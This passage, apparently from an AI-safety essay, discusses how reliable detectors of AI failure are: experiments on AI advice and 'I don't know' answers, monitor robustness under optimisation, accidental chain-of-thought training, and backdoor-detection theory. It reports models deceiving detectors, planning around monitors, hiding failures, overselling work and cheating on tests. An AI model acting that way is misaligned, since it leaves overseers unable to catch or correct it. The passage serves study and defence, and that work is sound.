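A person who receives a doubtful case should also be able to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice affects that willingness. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these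 questions wrong.

In the experiment with the largest effect, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

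The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results of the third of the four numbered studies, in which every question came with a reminder of the payments. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, calculated from the published averages.

| With payments | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score |
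|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | −5 |
| AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% | −60 |

Declining every question would have scored zero. The payments made people more careful. Without them, participants with AI declined only 2% of the time, got 11% right, and asked the AI for advice more often. But the payments removed only a small part of the AI's effect. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in many search engines. Participants then declined 1% of the time without payments and 7% with them.

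The researchers deliberately picked questions the AI would get wrong, so the drop in accuracy isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. Some newer models answered most of these questions correctly. The participants didn't know the advice was bad, and trusting a tool that is usually right elsewhere could be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the advice was too bad for the fall in "I don't know" answers to be sensible delegation. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct. The payments were also small, and no participant faced the consequences a doctor would.

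The experiments show how one silent failure can cause another. The AI gave a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, and people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know passed it on with more confidence. If the AI had abstained, they might have behaved more like the group without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test abstention or vary how confident the advice sounded, so their results don't show whether a hedged answer would preserve people's own doubts.

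The German screening study offers some evidence that experts respond to an AI's stated confidence. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Part of the difference must come from the scans, since those tagged normal were probably easier to read. The radiologists also rejected about half of the alerts, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI.

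Besides their expertise, the radiologists had the advantage of making their own judgement before an alert could appear, while the film participants could see the AI's answer before giving theirs. Asking people to commit to an answer first, even if it is "I don't know", might preserve more of their independent judgement, but neither study compared the two orders directly. It would also take more of the reviewers' time.

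## Whether the signals survive optimisation against them

Reviewers can respond only when a detector raises an alarm, and most of the experiments described so far tested detectors on failures that had not been optimised to evade them. How well a signal works in other settings depends on how much optimisation pressure it is under.

When nothing is optimising against a signal, failures are accidents. A developer can create pressure against the signal as a side effect of using a detector's outputs to train a model or choose between models, or of rewarding something that conflicts with the signal, such as sounding sure. The hardest case is a model that knows about the detector and plans around it. The table shows how well each signal is likely to hold up, and why.

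| Signal | No pressure | Pressure as a side effect | A model that plans around the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Useful, because it usually ranks right answers above wrong ones | Weaker if training rewards sounding sure, stronger if it rewards accurate percentages | Unreliable, because the model chooses what to report |
| Abstention | Useful when the model notices that it lacks something | Weaker if declining earns nothing, as on most benchmarks | Unreliable, because the model can answer when it should decline |
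| OOD detection | Useful for inputs that clearly differ from the reference data | Fairly robust if it reads only the inputs, which training doesn't change, but less so if it reads the model's activations | Little use, because the model can fail on inputs that look ordinary |
| MAD | Uneven on planted faults | Unproven, because training might favour faults that the detector can't tell from normal behaviour | Designed for this case, but nobody has shown that a method works |

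Confidence and abstention do worst against a planning model because the system under test reports both. Asking a model how sure it is, like asking an employee whether the accounts are in order, is a good way to find honest mistakes but not deliberate deception.

A probe depends on how training has shaped the model's activations, even though it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a detector that reads activations can produce either honest models or models that deceive without triggering the detector.

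A signal can weaken without the model planning it. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's list of ways current AI systems fall short. They oversell incomplete work, make failures less obvious and never express uncertainty about the quality of their own work. If graders reward work they find no fault in, training could favour all these habits.

Optimisation pressure doesn't always suppress a signal, though. Calibration rewards make stated confidence more accurate, but they need a grader with access to the correct answers, and the risk of losing the signal is greatest where the grader can't check the model's answers.

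OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced alignment test results, although such awareness is not the same as planning around a particular detector. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

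### What selection leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are bad. A detector flags 90 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. The developer replaces each flagged model with a new candidate from the same source and tests the replacement too. The accepted models then include 10 bad ones for every 900 good ones, or about 1.1% bad.

This is a large improvement on 10%. But every remaining bad model is a silent failure, and running the same detector on the accepted models again will find none of them. If optimisation against the detector has cut the catch rate to 50%, then 5.3% of the accepted models are bad.

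| Share of bad candidates caught | Good models accepted | Bad models accepted | Share of accepted models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The detector flags 90 of the first 1,000 candidates in the top row, 50 in the middle row and none in the bottom row. A developer who doesn't know how many candidates are bad could easily take this drop as a sign that the models have improved.

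A detector can be more useful for selecting models than for training them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a toy example by Matt MacDermott in which a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce bad models. A test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones, but a small change to a bad model is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains every model to pass, the bad ones probably make that small change, and only 10% of the models that pass are good. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, half of those that pass are good.

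*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a detector might also reduce the number of bad models. The net effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of good after passing = odds of good before the test × (pass rate of good models ÷ pass rate of bad models)

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the odds that a candidate is good are 9 to 1 before the test. All the good models pass and 10% of the bad ones do, so the odds after passing are 90 to 1. If training on the detector cuts its catch rate to 50%, the odds after passing fall to 18 to 1. To get back to 90 to 1, the training would also have to cut the share of bad candidates from 10% to about 2.2%, raising the odds before the test to 45 to 1.

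That could happen if the detector steers a model towards good behaviour early on, before the model is capable enough to fake the result. But the developer couldn't use the same detector to confirm this, because it would now miss half of the bad models.

A test can also become harmful. The reply to MacDermott describes a hypothetical test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly good model that admits its mistakes might fail this test, while a bad model that never admits any would pass. Training on such a test would directly penalise models for failing visibly.

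Throwing models away is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average. At the reply's figure of $10 billion per training run, this would cost about $56 billion for a model that is as likely to be bad as good. The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because one developer's models share data and methods, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. The reply suggests using a good detector on trial runs to find and drop bad training ideas. This seems sensible, though each round of selecting ideas by their test results also puts some optimisation pressure on the detector.

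### Pressure by accident

Developers sometimes optimise against a signal without meaning to. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, gives examples of what such monitoring has caught, including cheating on tasks and scheming.

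Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, much smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this if the inspector knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

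OpenAI made a similar mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the affected models, but OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough optimisation pressure to degrade the signal.

These accidents may not be the main source of pressure. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mostly because Anthropic's don't sharply separate reasoning from answers. Training on the answers would then also shape the reasoning. If so, a detector can come under optimisation pressure even when its verdicts are kept out of the reward.

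### A game between attacker and defender

In 2022, ARC suggested a hard test for mechanistic anomaly detection, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to insert a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalised a version of this test as a game. The models in the game are functions that answer yes or no, and both players' functions come from an agreed class.

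1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a source of inputs and an original function.
2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may disagree with the original on no more than a small share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

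The defender can read the whole function and see its answers on further random inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either the original, and nobody could tell which was backdoored.

#### Unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Rules that answer yes to every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer yes to a low number and no to a higher one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

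Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50% chance of losing by pure guessing.

The defender wins by rebuilding the original function. It records the suspect function's outputs on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and repeats this with many fresh samples. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on the given input, the defender flags the input.

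This works because a sample of the right size usually contains none of the answers that the backdoor changed. Suppose ε is one in a million, the VC dimension is 100 and each new function learns from 200,000 inputs. At least 80% of the samples then contain no changed answer, so most of the new functions should answer the trigger as the original would have. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. If the VC dimension were 100,000, the same calculation would give no guarantee, because 200,000 inputs would be too few to learn from reliably and larger samples would include too many changed answers.

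Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the result to a model that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. Bad behaviour common enough to fall outside the theorem's range would probably have appeared during training and been removed, so any that remains should be detectable in principle.

But the voting method is unlikely to work on such a model. The trigger isn't random if the model works out for itself when to misbehave. New models trained from scratch might also develop the same hidden goal, for the same reasons as the first, and then the majority would give the wrong answer. ARC concludes that the method exploits a flaw in the analogy.

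#### Limited computation

The exact voting method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied fast defenders, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. If the class is as expressive as neural networks, however, then under standard cryptographic assumptions every fast defender faces at least one attacker against which it cannot do noticeably better than guessing.

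This is a worst case, and ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. A looser version of the problem is more plausible, because trained networks are already very hard to read. The theorem also assumes the defender has only the finished function. ARC points out that a defender who knew the secret information used to build it could win easily, which is one reason ARC wants to watch models as they train.

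Detection can sometimes be much faster than learning. Christiano and colleagues' example is a decision tree, which checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches an answer. Suppose that the inputs are random bits, that trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and that the backdoor may change at most one answer in a trillion. The defender can simply count the checks and flag any input that needs 20 or more:

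- A random input reaches any particular endpoint 20 checks deep only about once in a million times. Even if all 1,000 endpoints were that deep, only about 0.1% of inputs would reach one, so false alarms are rare.
- Any input that matches the trigger on every bit that either tree checks also gets a changed answer. For such inputs to be as rare as one in a trillion, the two trees must make at least 40 checks on the trigger between them.
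- The trigger was random, so the original tree almost certainly makes fewer than 20 of those checks. The backdoored tree must make more than 20, and the defender flags the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function computes its answer, as MAD is supposed to. It never runs the function on any other input. They think such defences have a better chance of working on deceptive models than methods that learn a new model, but have few examples. The obvious extension to logical formulas is to check whether any part of the formula receives an unusual combination of inputs, but this doesn't always work. As with OOD detection, the guarantees so far depend on restricting the cases the detector may face.

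### Training against detectors

Many AI safety researchers think developers should never train a model on a detector of its reasoning or internal state. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers need such a detector to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on it destroys that ability. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the argument, which says that such training favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The Frontier Model Forum makes a milder recommendation that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

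Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, disagrees with treating the use of internals in training as forbidden. Nanda isn't sure it would help in frontier models but thinks researchers should find out. All alignment training rewards some measurable stand-in for good behaviour, such as an answer that looks good to a judge, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow outputs for this purpose but not internals. A model's internals might even reveal something its outputs can't, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

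Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, replied that developers need a detector that was not used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or the detector may have stopped working. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and some may still work when others have failed.

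Schoen's point seems decisive for silent failures, since only an independent check can distinguish the two explanations. It doesn't rule out training on a detector, but a developer needs at least two detectors with different weaknesses before training on either. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly proposes that developers use some detectors in training, save the rest for evaluation, and normally not deploy a model caught scheming.

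The experiments don't support a general rule that signals survive optimisation or that they fail under it. In Cundy and Gleave's tests, training was more likely to produce honest models when the detector caught most lies, when the training method allowed less exploration, and when a penalty kept the model close to an honest original. They recommend all three, plus a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on one dataset, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for much more capable models.

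The penalty may have side effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a similar penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its actions, while the reasoning of the model trained without one did match. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest a training setting that protects one signal could damage another.

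A developer can also respond to an alarm without penalising the model for setting it off. If a model passes its coding tests through a loophole, the developer can close the loophole, which removes the reward for cheating whether or not the detector would have noticed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests having a model describe the misbehaviour in general terms and then training on the principle the misbehaviour violated, in the hope that the lesson will cover cases the detector misses. Dropping the flagged examples from training is simpler, but it leaves in subtle misbehaviour that raised no alarm.

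### Combining detectors and seeking guarantees

A second detector helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. In the selection example, the first detector left 10 bad models for every 900 good ones. If the second catches 80% of bad models and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, 2 of the 10 remain, or about 0.2% of accepted models. If the two detectors miss mostly the same models and the second catches only 1 of the 10, the share of bad models is still about 1%.

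Catch rates measured separately don't show whether two detectors miss the same failures. The developer has to test the second detector on the failures the first one missed, which are hard to collect because they are silent. Results measured without optimisation pressure are also only a rough guide, because two probes that make different errors on ordinary questions could both fail after training changes the activations they read.

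The safest combinations probably include a check that doesn't depend on the model. A program that confirms an X-ray file exists, or compares a payment with the invoice, works the same way however the model has been trained. Such checks cover only the failures that someone anticipated. Adding detectors also means more false alarms, because two that each flag 1% of normal cases can together flag up to 2%. Even the 0.2% figure is too optimistic for a model that has information about both detectors, since it would select failures that neither detects.

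A worst-case guarantee would avoid this problem because it would hold even for a model that training or planning had shaped to defeat the detector. The Alignment Research Center wants such a guarantee for its estimates of catastrophic risk. But the proofs about backdoors cover only classes of functions that a fast algorithm can learn and simple structures such as decision trees. The best experimental methods, such as functional attribution, have no such guarantee.

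The theorems allow for an attacker who knows the detection method, but they don't cover frontier models that select their own triggers. Experiments have tested real networks, though mostly ones that were not optimised to evade detection.

### Whether an imperfect alarm is worth having

Even the weakened detector in the selection example cuts the share of bad models from 10% to 5.3%. Many failures, such as findings invented for missing X-rays, involve no optimisation pressure, and a simple alarm can catch them. The Frontier Model Forum describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet". This monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning, because current models can't do much of that reasoning without writing it down.

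An alarm can be useful even if it doesn't stop a release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that detecting misalignment would let researchers study ways to prevent or remove it, and might win some extra support for dealing with the problem. Its main reservation is that people may refuse to take expensive action based on a reading from inside a model if they can't also see the model doing something wrong. A MAD alarm would face an extreme form of this difficulty, since it is meant for outputs that look good.

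The case against imperfect alarms is that people rely on them too much. If the developer believes the catch rate is still 90% when it has fallen to 50%, they will expect 1.1% of the accepted models to be bad, when the true figure is almost five times as high. If they therefore deploy twice as many models, slightly more bad models will be in use than with no detector. Redwood Research similarly worries that, after accidental training on the chain of thought, developers might miss bad behaviour or conclude from misleading reasoning that it was unintentional.

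The danger is in overestimating how many faulty models a detector catches, so a detector known to catch 50% can be safer than one assumed to catch 90%. A developer can check for this by adding models with planted faults to the candidates and counting how many the detector catches. The planted models should go through the same training and selection as the rest, because these processes can't have made a fault harder to detect if it was added at the end. Even then, the count may be too high if planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones.
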